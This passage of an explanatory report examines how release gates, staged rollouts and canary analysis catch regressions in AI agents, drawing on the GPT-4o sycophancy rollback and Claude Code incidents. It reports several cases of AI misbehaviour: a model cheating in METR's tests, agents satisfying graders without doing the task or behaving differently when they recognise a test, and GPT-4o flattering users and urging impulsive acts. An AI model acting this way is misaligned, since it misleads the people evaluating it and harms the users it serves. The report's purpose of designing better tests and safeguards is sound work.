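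*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposes a simpler rule for machine-learning competitions, where teams submit entries repeatedly and see their scores on a leaderboard. The leaderboard shows a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. With a five-point margin, the displayed score can improve only about 20 times, so it reveals little about the hidden data. The rule guarantees that the displayed score stays close to the true score of the team's best entry, and the possible error grows very slowly with the number of entries. Even so, the proof requires roughly 34,000 cases for 100 entries and a ten-point tolerance.

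These guarantees hold even when a competitor tries to mislead the leaderboard, and ordinary use may do much less damage. When Blum and Hardt rescored a real competition of 1,785 entries with the Ladder, the ranking barely changed, and they found little overfitting in the original. They suggest that competitors who check only whether an entry clearly beats their last one are already following the Ladder unknowingly.

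The Ladder has two weaknesses as a gate. It returns the same result for a candidate that is slightly worse and one that is much worse, so it can't report regressions. It also assumes one record per competitor. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the data needed grow in proportion to the number of accounts, so ten developers with separate records would need about ten times as many cases.

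### How much the developer learns

Dwork and colleagues also prove a more general result, which suits gates well. The risk of overfitting depends on how much information the answers can carry. If a developer learns only "pass" or "fail", ten successive attempts can produce at most 1,023 different candidates, whatever her strategy. A test set large enough to measure all 1,023 accurately is therefore safe. With Hoeffding's inequality, a ten-point tolerance and 95% confidence, the argument gives these sizes:

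| What the developer learns after each of ten attempts | Cases needed |
|---|---:|
| Nothing until the end | 300 |
| Pass or fail | 531 |
| The exact pass rate | about 3,900 |

A gate that returns only a verdict can therefore stay reliable over many more attempts than a dashboard with exact scores, but it doesn't show a developer what to fix. The shop could give her an open set of cases with full transcripts and keep a hidden set that returns only the verdict. AgentDevel's 44-point gap between development and held-out results suggests that the open set can't also be used to decide what ships.

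### When the score becomes the goal

Developers also design changes specifically to raise a score. The economist Charles Goodhart remarked in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down when people use them for control. According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), Keith Hoskin later reworded the remark and Marilyn Strathern popularised it. The usual version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four variants, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises.

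Regressional Goodhart occurs because a score tracks the goal imperfectly. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. Picking the highest-scoring of the shop's 20 wordings is another example, because it also selects for luck. *Embedded Agency* calls this the easiest variant to correct, because a team can estimate how much of a score is luck. If the true quality of candidates varies by one point and chance adds 2.3 points, only about 16% of a measured lead is likely to be real. A five-point lead then suggests a true gain of about 0.8 points.

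In extremal Goodhart, a score is pushed so high that its usual link to the goal no longer holds. The shop might reward its agent for settling requests in fewer messages. Cutting a conversation from nine messages to five may remove needless questions, but cutting it to one may remove the identity check. The shop could not foresee this from data on conversations of five to nine messages.

Causal Goodhart occurs when a score is correlated with the goal but does not cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses answer length as an example. Informative answers may be both longer and better, but selecting for length alone produces longer answers that are no better. The shop might notice that conversations in which the agent looks up the order usually end well. If that is because customers with an order number tend to have simple requests, a gate that requires a lookup will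 increase lookups without improving results.

In adversarial Goodhart, someone deliberately games the measure. A developer who knows the 30 refusal cases could add an instruction for each one, and the agent would pass without getting better at refusing new ones. Running the same cases more times wouldn't reveal the problem, because the agent does pass them.

Optimising a score too far can be useless or harmful. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call these the weak and strong forms of Goodhart's law. They prove that which form occurs depends on how often the score and the goal differ by very large amounts. If a few possible candidates score far better than they deserve, a search for the highest score will eventually find them. A team that tests thousands of generated prompts has more reason to worry about such candidates than a team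 that tests five.

### Agents that exploit graders or recognise tests

In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* described the models in its experiments as too weak to manipulate a measure deliberately, and warned that this could change. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating in METR's tests shows that it had changed by 2026.

A gate that runs repeatedly will also select for changes that lead an agent to satisfy the grader without doing the task. Suppose 2% of proposed changes do this and always pass. If 10% of the other changes pass, these exploits make up 17% of what the gate ships. Making the gate stricter without fixing the grader raises that share, to 29% if only 5% of the other changes pass.

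An agent that behaves differently when it recognises a test causes a different error. Suppose the shop's agent recognises 60% of the refusal tests and refuses correctly in all of them, but refuses only 80% of improper claims when it doesn't recognise a test. It scores 92% in testing but refuses only 80% of customers' improper claims. If a new version recognises 90% of the tests and otherwise behaves the same, its test score rises to 98%, but it still refuses only 80% of customers' improper claims.

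Teams need separate defences against the two problems. To prevent exploitation, *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) requires the grader, the test data and the record of past tests to be kept in a protected layer that no candidate can alter. An agent could still recognise a test, so the shop could write its cases to resemble real conversations. It could also have people grade a sample of real refund claims and compare the result with the test score. A gap of 18 points would be a warning, though it could also mean that the test claims are easier than the real ones.

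### Tests that go out of date

A test can become less useful even if nobody adapts to it. Once every version passes a case, that case can still catch a regression but can no longer show an improvement. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) points out that a gate requiring a minimum gain can then become impossible to pass. If the maximum score is 100% and the gate requires a gain of more than five points, no candidate can replace an agent that already scores 95%.

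Users' requests also change. If the shop starts selling subscriptions, and 30% of its conversations soon concern them, a suite written earlier won't include any. An agent that handles 91.5% of the old requests and 60% of the new ones will still score 91.5% on the suite, but it will handle only about 82% of actual conversations. A new policy can even reverse the right answer to an existing test case. If the shop extends its refund period from 30 days to 60, an agent will pass the old refusal case for a day 45 claim by wrongly refusing the refund.

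Updates to the judge can change the scores too. Suppose the shop's judge used to fail 80% of bad replies and now fails 90%. The score of an unchanged agent whose replies are good 82% of the time drops from 81.5% to 79.7%. If the gate compares a candidate's new score with a baseline score stored before the update, the candidate will look worse than it should because the judge improved.

### Agents that change themselves

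Some agents propose changes to their own prompts, tools or workflows and keep those that pass a test. A single run can apply the same gate hundreds of times. The usual rule, often called greedy acceptance, keeps any change that raises the score.

*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) measured what that rule does when there is nothing to gain. Small language models solved school mathematics problems while another model suggested edits to their prompts. Greedy acceptance adopted 13 to 21 edits per run, and 72 to 100% of them did not improve results on fresh problems. The weakest model lost 4.9 points.

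PACE replaces greedy acceptance with a betting test. The gate runs both versions on the same problems and ignores those where they get the same result. It starts with one unit of imaginary money and, on each remaining problem, bets half of what it has that the candidate will win. A win multiplies the money by 1.5, and a loss halves it. The gate accepts the candidate if the money reaches 20 units, which has at most a 5% chance of ever happening if the candidate is no better. Eight straight wins are enough, as are ten wins and one loss. The shop's candidate, with 15 repaired cases and 9 broken ones, would finish with 0.86 units.

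In the same experiment, PACE accepted fewer than one edit per run. In another, which included one real improvement, PACE accepted that improvement every time and nothing else. With greedy acceptance, 30 to 42% of the adopted edits were false. These experiments tested three small models from one family, with three to five runs each. PACE also gave up some real progress, capturing 14 points on average when the available gain was only 18.

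The 5% limit in PACE applies to each candidate separately, so over 100 worthless candidates the gate may accept about five. The proof assumes that the test problems remain fair to each new candidate, but the experiments reused the same 40 problems round after round. ZayxShawn treats the effect of this reuse as an empirical question.

### Spending an error budget

*Statistical Gödel Machines* sets one limit for the whole series. The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change is useful. Wu and colleagues replace the proof with a statistical test and divide a fixed error budget among all attempts. If the total budget is δ, attempt number k may use

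αₖ = δ / [k(k + 1)]

These shares add up to δ however long the series continues. The probability of ever accepting a change that brings no improvement is therefore at most δ, provided that each test is valid for its candidate. With δ at 5% and PACE's way of betting, the requirements would rise as follows:

| Attempt | Share of the budget | Money needed to accept | Straight wins needed |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
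| 1 | 2.5% | 40 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.83% | 120 | 12 |
| 10 | 0.045% | 2,200 | 19 |
| 100 | 0.0005% | 202,000 | 31 |

The number of straight wins required to pass grows slowly with repeated attempts, but small improvements rarely produce long winning streaks. In one setting that Wu and colleagues examined, a gate limited to 512 observations had a 29% chance of passing a modest real improvement at a 5% error level, and a 4.6% chance at the stricter level for the tenth attempt. Even the best possible test would have passed it only 14.6% of the time at that stricter level.

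The experiments give little reason to prefer the lifetime budget to a separate 5% limit per test. In a numerical task with 2,000 simulated series of changes, a quick screening test alone accepted at least one useless or harmful change in 76.5% of series. The budgeted gate accepted none and ended with a slightly better result, but used 8.9 times as many comparisons as the screening test. A separate 5% test for each change also accepted none, and it used fewer comparisons than the budgeted gate and ended with a marginally better result. In a second set of simulations, the budget reduced the share of series with a false acceptance from 3–4% to about 0.2%. However, almost all the false acceptances it prevented were of changes with no effect, and it ended with less total improvement.

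The gate also ran twice on a real image classifier. On the second attempt, the best of three new versions gained 0.43 points on the development data. On 25,000 new draws from a separate set of images, it scored 0.02 points below the version it was meant to replace, and the gate rejected it.

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) limits the expected share of accepted changes that are seriously worse, instead of the chance of accepting even one. Under its method, TRUST, each acceptance lowers the evidence required of later candidates. With the paper's 30% limit divided equally over 30 rounds, the first candidate needs an evidence score of 100. The requirement falls to 50 after one acceptance and to about 33 after two. A language model can assign more of the 30% to promising candidates, and the guarantee holds even if its judgment is wrong.

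They compared several gates on two language models and three sets of tasks, with five runs of each combination. These are averages over the six combinations:

| Gate | Final gain | Accepted changes that were not improvements |
|---|---:|---:|
| Greedy | 23.6 points | 45.6% |
| PACE | 22.4 points | 1.1% |
| Lifetime budget, Hoeffding test | 2.8 points | 0% |
| TRUST | 24.8 points | 2.8% |

The lifetime budget did badly here, but Hoeffding's test is itself very cautious, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the budget. Greedy acceptance finished only about a point behind TRUST despite its many false acceptances, but it was less stable. Its worst drop during a run averaged five points, compared with less than a tenth of a point for TRUST.

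TRUST's guarantee is weaker than these results. It counts a change as unacceptable only if the change makes the agent at least ten points worse, and it allows an expected 30% of accepted changes to be that bad. A series of nine-point losses would not violate the guarantee, yet this is the kind of slow decline that worries researchers who run non-inferiority trials. The method also reuses its test cases and uses a stricter acceptance threshold to compensate. Without that correction, the share of false acceptances in one setting rose from 10% to 23%, and Gao and colleagues have no way to calculate the right correction from data.

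Any of these guarantees can fail if an accepted change alters the tasks the agent receives. If the shop's agent becomes more generous with refunds, for example, more people may attempt improper claims. Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, runs both versions side by side on the same tasks, adjusts the test for such shifts and leaves the agent unchanged when in doubt. Wu and colleagues note that this combination has not been proved safe.

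### Keeping a test set useful

Hidden cases last longer if the gate uses only some of them at a time. Suppose the shop writes 300 refusal cases and draws 30 at random for each candidate. After ten candidates, about 65% of the cases will have appeared, and after twenty, about 88%, so the shop has to keep writing new cases. It also has to run the baseline on each new draw, because one draw may be harder than another.

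A team can retire a hidden set after a fixed number of verdicts, or sooner if scores on fresh cases fall well below those on the old ones. Retired cases can move to the open set, where they still catch old faults. But fresh cases don't restore a used-up error budget. Wu and colleagues warn that restarting the count cancels the original guarantee, and that a change to the grader or the goal needs its own justification.

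A team can record the judge's exact model, instructions and settings with every score. Before switching to a new judge, it can have both judges grade the same stored transcripts and check the disagreements by hand. This shows how much of a change in scores comes from the judge, but each switch requires a new round of human labelling.

Periodic human audits can find faults that the tests and the judge don't cover, but they are too small to find rare ones. If reviewers see no defect in 100 randomly chosen conversations, the true rate could still be almost 3%. The audit should also stay out of everyday decisions, because if developers revise their changes to do well in it, they can overfit to it as they would to any other test. In ZayxShawn's experiments, the 120 problems that measured false acceptances never influenced which edits the gate accepted.

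Replacing old tests improves coverage but makes it harder to compare versions over time. Suppose the baseline passes 29 of the shop's 30 old refusal cases and 25 of 30 new ones. A chart of refusal scores would show a 13-point drop, though the agent is the same. Running the baseline on both sets before retiring the old one gives an estimate of the difference in difficulty, which can be used to adjust later scores. With 30 cases in each set, that estimate has a standard error of about 7.5 points, and after four replacements the combined standard error is about 15 points. The adjustment also assumes that the new cases are harder by the same amount for every version.

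Replacing the test cases doesn't make the gate's next verdict less reliable, because both the candidate and the baseline can run on the new cases. However, the team can no longer compare scores across many releases, which it needs to do to notice a slow decline. It can restore this comparison by running an archived version of the agent on each new test set, but only while the provider still offers the model that version used.

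## What have gates missed in released products, and what catches it afterwards?

A gate's verdict is a prediction about how a version will behave with real users, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both published detailed accounts of predictions that failed. OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update in April 2025, days after it had passed review. A year later, Anthropic traced weeks of complaints about Claude Code to three separate changes. User feedback helped expose all four faults.

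### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was the model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. On April 24, OpenAI began releasing an update that was supposed to make better use of user feedback, memories of past chats and fresher data. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update made the model more sycophantic. The model flattered people, and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

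OpenAI builds each update from many adjustments to training, which it often tests separately and then combines. It reviewed the combined model with four kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | What it covers | Result for this update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat quality, personality | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide | Did not stop the launch |
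| Hands-on testing by experts | How the model feels to use | Some testers found it slightly off |
| Small A/B test | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences, usage | Users seemed to like it |

None of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on a chatbot, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

One of the adjustments rewarded the model during training for thumbs-up ratings from users, and the A/B test then judged the model partly by the same ratings. A model trained this way will probably get better ratings whether or not its answers have improved, so the good A/B result was weaker evidence than it looked. OpenAI also believes that the adjustments together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

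OpenAI then launched the update because the scores were favourable, despite the unease of a few testers, and later called this the wrong decision. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a commentary on OpenAI's post, the software developer Willison (2025) considers this the biggest mistake. But an automatic gate using the same scores would have shipped the update too. The failure happened both because a measure was missing and because people decided to trust the existing measures over testers who had noticed something those measures didn't cover.

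Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, though some were concerned about tone and style. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, relaying New York Times reporting, says the team responsible for the model's tone found the version too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. The version had won its A/B tests because users came back more often. If the newspaper is right, staff had identified the actual fault, and the decision to launch is harder to defend.

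The rollout reached everyone on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from user feedback and internal signals that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would give hands-on testing more weight and, in some cases, let volunteers try a model before release.

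Three months later, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported sycophancy scores of 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o and 0.052 for its successor, gpt-5-main, where lower is better. These scores come from a fixed set of messages that resemble real traffic. In early A/B tests with real users, sycophantic replies were less common with gpt-5-main, by 69% among free users and 75% among paying ones.

OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, so the model may have learned what the grader accepts. This gives the offline result the same weakness as the thumbs-up ratings. The live result is better evidence because users chose the prompts, but if OpenAI used the same grader for both results, any sycophancy the grader misses could be left out of both.

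The GPT-5 system card shows that OpenAI now measures sycophancy, but it gives no score at which OpenAI would have withheld the model, so it doesn't show that a bad result would stop a release. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, on a model update from October 2025, adds test sets, including one on emotional reliance. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of chatbot interfaces, cites legal filings which allege that the testing described in the GPT-5 card is woefully inadequate for behaviours that could lead to tragedies.

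### Three changes to Claude Code

Anthropic published its account of the Claude Code complaints on April 23, 2026. The instruction about reply length that it withdrew after four days was the last of three changes:

| Change | In service | What users noticed | What the checks had shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort cut from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Less intelligent work | Slightly worse results, much shorter waits |
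| Old reasoning cleared from idle sessions | March 26 to April 10 | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tool | No fault |
| Word limits on replies | April 16 to April 20 | Worse coding | No regression |

The first change was a human decision about a trade-off. At high effort, the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. Anthropic's tests found a slight loss in quality at lower effort, which Anthropic accepted in return for faster answers, but users disagreed with that choice. Anthropic then made the setting easier to find, but most people stayed on the default. The slight average loss may also have hidden larger losses on hard tasks.

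The second change contained a bug. When a user returned to a session after more than an hour, the program was supposed to discard the model's old reasoning once, to make resuming cheaper. Instead, it discarded the reasoning on every later turn, so the model kept working without the reasoning behind its earlier choices. The change passed human and automated code review, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by Anthropic staff.

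The bug got through partly because it appeared only in sessions that had sat idle for an hour, which the tests evidently did not cover well enough. Staff were also using software that differed from what users had. An internal experiment with message queues made the bug harder to reproduce, and an unrelated change to how the program displayed reasoning suppressed it in most command-line sessions, even when Anthropic tested the external build. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause. It then ran its automated code reviewer on the faulty edits again. With access to all the relevant code, Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 did not.

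The third change passed a weak test. The new instruction limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final replies to 100 words unless the task needed more. The 3% drop came to light only during the investigation, when Anthropic ran ablations, which means removing lines from the prompt to see what each one does, on a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed the drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. (A drop that small also takes many runs to confirm.)

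Anthropic says that the instruction did its damage in combination with other prompt changes. Ablation, which removes lines one at a time, shows what each line contributes to the present prompt, but it can also miss pairs of lines that cause harm only together, and a 20-line prompt has 190 possible pairs.

### How users found the decline

The three changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general, uneven decline. Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March, but at first it could not tell them from normal variation in feedback. Neither its tests nor its staff's use reproduced the problem at first.

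Stella Laurenzo, a director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports that she found a shift from researching code before editing it towards editing first. TechRadar's *AMD AI head slams Anthropic's coding tool after months of frustration* adds that her team's automatic checks for giving up early, dodging responsibility or asking for needless permission recorded no violations until early March, then about ten a day.

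Laurenzo connected the decline to a February setting that hid the model's reasoning. Anthropic replied that the setting affected only the display. The causes Anthropic later identified match many of the symptoms she reported, but they don't explain a decline that began in February. One demanding team can detect a change from its logs without being able to tell what caused it.

One person quoted by InfoQ pointed out that a drop in quality is obvious in conversation, where the user can correct it, but may stay hidden in an automated pipeline until three tasks later. Another claimed that instructions about brevity remained in the prompt after Anthropic said it had removed them. The phrases that user quoted differ from the sentence Anthropic removed, so the complaint may concern older instructions.

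### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic promised to run a broad suite of evaluations for each model on every change to the system prompt, continue its ablations, and have more staff use the exact public build. It also promised a waiting period and a gradual rollout for any change that might make the model less capable.

Staff have since described several of these controls in use in a July interview, *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026). Thariq Shihipar said that the system prompt has a designated owner who must approve every change. Different models now have different prompts. Cat Wu described a suite of external tests, a larger internal suite, and new tests for habits that annoy users, such as stopping after two of five parts to ask whether to continue. She said "We don't have complete confidence" when asked whether the team could be sure that a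 prompt edit was an improvement.

*How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, with Addy Osmani and Morgan Westlee Lunt, 2026) describes the release process in October. Changes go first to Anthropic's employees, then to a "latest" channel, and later to a "stable" one. @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」 1日3万の変更をさばくAnthropicが明かす、差し戻し40％減のコードレビュー術*, a Japanese summary of the post, adds that system prompt edits count as medium risk and need one person's approval.

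It is less clear whether more staff now use the exact public build. Giving employees new features early helps find faults in those features, but it also means they aren't using the public version, which is why they missed the March bug, so a company needs some staff on each version.

Anthropic's main evidence of success is that the share of code changes it had to reverse fell by more than 40% between June and September, while the number of changes more than doubled. If the number of changes had exactly doubled and the share reversed had fallen by exactly 40%, the number of reversals would have risen by 20%. A reversal also requires someone to notice the fault, and nobody reversed the March 4 change for 34 days.

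### Replay and shadow running

After a candidate version passes its tests, a team can run it on recorded conversations with real users and compare its replies with the baseline's before the new version affects anyone. This replay includes requests that nobody thought to write as test cases. It would have helped with GPT-4o only if OpenAI had also graded the replies for sycophancy.

Replaying an agent's conversations is harder than replaying single questions. Suppose a customer of the shop gave an order number in her second message because the baseline asked for it. If the candidate tries to settle everything in its first reply without asking, her recorded answer no longer makes sense. To avoid this, the shop can give the candidate the real conversation up to a certain point and grade only its next step. The shop also has to restore its database to the state it was in that day, or the agent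 will see that the customer has already received her refund.

In shadow running, the candidate receives a copy of each live request while the baseline serves the customer. The program discards the candidate's replies and blocks any tool call that would change something. The shop could count how often the candidate tries to pay a refund that the baseline refuses, and have someone review those cases. The records are current, but each request costs roughly twice as much to process, and customers can't react to replies they never see. If the program blocks a refund, it must return a made-up result to the candidate, and everything the candidate does next depends on that result.

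A team can run the gate itself in shadow mode, recording its verdicts without enforcing them. Anthropic's Claude Approvals lets Claude approve code changes that meet a policy written by the team. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (2026), Anthropic recommends that most customers start in observe-only mode before requiring the tool's approval. The shop could run its refund gate in shadow mode for a month and count how many good changes it would have blocked.

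### Staged rollout, waiting and rollback

In a staged rollout, the candidate serves perhaps 1% of users, then 5%, then 25%, expanding only while the measurements stay acceptable. Users should be chosen at random for a fair comparison, because employees and people who opt into early versions use a product differently from everyone else. The shop should assign each customer, rather than each message, to an agent so that nobody switches agents in the middle of a conversation.

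Teams often control exposure with feature flags, switches that turn new behaviour on or off without installing new software. Help Net Security's *Claude.ai is about 3x faster after 3,000+ changes* (2026) describes how Anthropic's engineers merged more than 3,000 changes in two weeks to speed up its chat service. They put risky changes behind nearly 200 flags and gave the riskiest to employees first. Anthropic reports no customer-facing incident or rollback. The engineers had a clear target because they could count processor instructions exactly and automatically reject any edit that raised the count, but nobody has a comparable count for how well a prompt works.

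The engineers removed more than half of the flags by the end. Each flag doubles the number of possible versions of a product, so ten flags allow 1,024 combinations, and no team tests them all. Such combinations can hide bugs. For example, two unrelated experiments helped hide the Claude Code bug.

A waiting period, or soak, keeps a version at one stage for a minimum time even if its measurements look good, because some faults take time to appear. A session can't sit idle for an hour in a 30-minute test, and the shop may not learn of a wrongful refund until it reconciles its accounts at the end of the month. The wait should therefore be longer than the slowest process that could reveal a fault. But waiting doesn't help if nobody measures the fault. OpenAI's small A/B test was already a limited release, and OpenAI took its results as a reason to continue.

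Automatic rollback returns users to the baseline when a measurement crosses a limit. Flagger, an open-source release tool, can check every minute what share of requests succeed and how long requests take. According to the Flux documentation page *Metrics Analysis*, Flagger reverses the release if performance drops during these checks. A wrongful refund could pass both checks, because the request succeeds and may well be fast.

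Rollback works only if the baseline is still ready to run. Turning off a flag takes moments, but OpenAI needed about a day to restore its earlier model without disrupting the service. Its emergency edit to the system prompt was quicker, but OpenAI says system prompts have a more limited effect on a model's output than training changes do.

### How Kayenta judges a release

Netflix and Google developed Kayenta, the part of Spinnaker that judges canary releases automatically. It produces the weighted score described earlier, in which a critical failure sets the total to zero. Google Cloud's *Introducing Kayenta* presents it as a replacement for manual checks, which are slow and can miss bad releases.

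Kayenta compares the canary with a fresh copy of the baseline rather than with the servers already in production. Spinnaker recommends starting both at the same time, with the same number of servers and the same amount and type of traffic. A server that has run for days may respond faster than a new one because its cache has filled, so comparing a new canary with old servers could make a harmless change look slow.

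For each metric, such as response time, Kayenta collects a series of measurements from both groups and can remove extreme outliers. It then applies the Mann-Whitney U test, which compares the two sets of values without assuming that they follow a bell curve. Spinnaker gives three conditions for marking a metric as worse:

- The 98% confidence interval for the difference must lie entirely outside a tolerance band around zero.
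- The size of the change must exceed a limit that the team sets, such as a 20% increase.
- The change must be in a direction that the team has chosen to watch.

The band extends a quarter of the estimated difference on either side of zero. If the canary seems 100 milliseconds slower, the whole interval must lie above 25 milliseconds to count as a slowdown, so an interval of 30 to 170 counts but one of 10 to 190 doesn't. If the estimate is roughly normally distributed, the difference must be at least 3.1 standard errors, which lowers the false-alarm rate for a single metric from 2% to about 0.2%.

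The band shrinks with the difference, so it doesn't stop Kayenta from flagging trivial differences. With enough data, Kayenta can flag a slowdown of one millisecond, and by default any increase exceeds the size limit. A team that doesn't care about one millisecond has to set a higher limit.

Noisy data cause the opposite error. In one of Spinnaker's examples, the team allows a 20% increase in response time and the canary is 23% slower, but the metric still passes because the measurements vary so much that the confidence interval includes slowdowns under 20%. Kayenta fails a metric only when the whole interval is outside the tolerance, so a metric with too little data tends to pass. Spinnaker recommends at least 50 measurements of each metric per run.

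The shop could use Kayenta with 12 metrics in three groups. It gives the first group a weight of 50 and the second 30, and the third automatically gets the remaining 20:

| Group | Metrics that pass | Group score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Service: response time, errors, server load and two others | 5 of 5 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Conversations: length, repeat contacts and three others | 4 of 5 | 80 | 30 | 24 |
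| Refunds: number paid, average amount | 1 of 2 | 50 | 20 | 10 |
| Total | 10 of 12 | | | 84 |

Spinnaker suggests three runs of an hour each, with thresholds of 75 and 95. The canary fails immediately if any run scores below 75, and the last run has to reach 95. A score of 84 is marginal under these thresholds. A canary can pass with scores of 80, 80 and 96 but fail with 100, 100 and 94. *Google taps Netflix for open source canary analysis* reports that Kayenta can also prompt a person for approval.

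If the shop marks the number of refunds as critical, with a limit of 20%, and the canary issues 27% more refunds, the score drops from 84 to 0, provided the difference is statistically clear. Without that mark, the score depends heavily on how the shop groups its metrics. One failing metric in a group of 20 gives a group score of 95, so if that were the only group, the canary would pass. Spinnaker advises putting an important metric in its own group or marking it as critical.

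Missing data can also hide errors. For error counts, a team can set Kayenta to treat missing values as zeros, on the assumption that no record means no error. But if the canary's logging breaks, its error count becomes zero even when errors are occurring.

According to Spinnaker, its default method uses simpler scoring because people need to understand why a release passed or failed. A team can rerun the analysis on stored monitoring data to check whether a configuration would have caught a known bad release.

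### What server metrics miss in an agent

Spinnaker recommends tracking response time, errors and server load. On those measures, two of Anthropic's three changes would probably have looked like improvements, because less reasoning and shorter replies both save time. But the third, the caching bug, made the server reprocess more of the conversation each time the program discarded old reasoning. Anthropic thinks this is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected. A canary that tracked how much text each session reprocessed might have caught the bug, provided the canary ran long enough to include idle sessions.

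GPT-4o's sycophancy would not have changed any of the three measures. To detect a fault like that, a team has to grade a sample of live replies, so the canary has the same problems with judges and sample sizes as the gate before it.

### Rare harms need a lot of traffic

If the shop receives 1,000 improper claims a month, about four arrive during a three-hour canary. If the candidate serves 5% of customers, it would receive any of those claims in fewer than one in five canaries.

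A longer trial would help, but it would have to run for about a month. In that time the candidate would receive about 50 improper claims, roughly the number the shop needs for a 90% chance of detecting a fall in correct refusals from 96.7% to 80%. If correct refusals had fallen that far, the candidate would pay about ten of the 50, where the baseline would have paid one or two. Someone would also have to work out which claims were improper, because live requests aren't labelled with the right answer.

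The total number of refunds is easier to count but harder to interpret. Suppose the shop also receives 1,000 valid claims a month. At the rates in its test results, the baseline would pay about 833 refunds and the candidate 1,060, or 27% more. Of the 227 extra refunds, 60 would go to customers who were owed the money. The increase is a good reason to pause the rollout and read some conversations, but the shop can't tell from the total alone how many of the extra refunds were valid.

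Some harms are far rarer. If an agent does serious damage in one conversation out of 100,000, a team needs about 300,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it once. OpenAI says emotional dependency and mental distress are hard to measure partly because they are rare in conversations. Large companies have enough traffic to find such cases, but many people may have encountered them by then.

### When users like the harm

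A staged rollout relies on a bad version making users unhappy or visibly worsening their behaviour. But a customer who receives a refund he wasn't entitled to may give the agent a thumbs-up and return to the shop. The regression would then raise satisfaction, as GPT-4o's regression raised approval.

*A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users*, a forum post, describes a tutoring model that teaches less in each session so that students come back more often. A company that judged versions by return visits would prefer that model, even if nobody had intended the effect. The post adds that A/B tests have probably not shaped models much so far, because each test only chooses between two versions. The effect on models would be stronger if a company tested thousands of versions, or trained a model directly on return visits, as OpenAI did with ratings.

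In its first post on the rollback, OpenAI blamed too much emphasis on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction takes longer to measure, and it could still favour a chatbot that people have come to depend on. The shop needs at least one measure that customer approval can't raise, such as an accountant's review of 50 random refunds each week.

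### Actions that a rollback cannot undo

Rolling back an agent restores its instructions but doesn't undo the refunds it paid, the files it deleted or the emails it sent, whereas rolling back a website normally restores what its users see. Any false notes the agent left in customer records also remain, and the restored version may read and act on them.

The damage from a faulty version depends on how many people it reaches, how often it goes wrong and how long the team takes to notice. At full release, the shop's candidate would issue about 39 extra wrongful refunds a week. At a 5% release, it would issue about two, so a small first stage limits the loss even if the team is slow to notice the fault. A small stage protects much less against an action that is ruinous even once, because an agent that can delete the customer database could do so during a 1% release.

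A team can make some actions reversible for a while. The shop could hold each refund for 24 hours before sending the money, and hide deleted records for 30 days before erasing them. If the metrics trigger a rollback within those periods, the program can cancel the pending refunds and restore the records. The delay has to be longer than the time it takes to detect a fault, but it also makes customers with valid claims wait for their money.

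## Do frontier AI developers let scores decide a release?

Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable models, mostly use scores to decide when people should investigate further, and leave the release decision to senior staff. Their safety rules cover rare, large-scale harms, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon, so waiting for problems to show up in a staged rollout would be reckless. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published such rules.

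These rules treat some test results in the opposite way from the shop's gate. A high score on a test of hacking skill counts against release, because it suggests that a criminal could use the model to hack.

### METR's rule for developers behind the frontier

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a template for companies whose models are well behind the leaders. It treats a model as safe to develop and deploy, as far as catastrophic risk is concerned, if the model scores below a limit on every listed test of general ability and every listed test related to a dangerous skill, and has had no special training on chemical or biological data.

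Each developer fills in its own limits, which should be conservatively below what the best models of early 2024 achieved. METR lists reference scores to help:

| Test | GPT-4o | o1 or o1-preview | Human experts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 85.7% | 91.8% | not listed |
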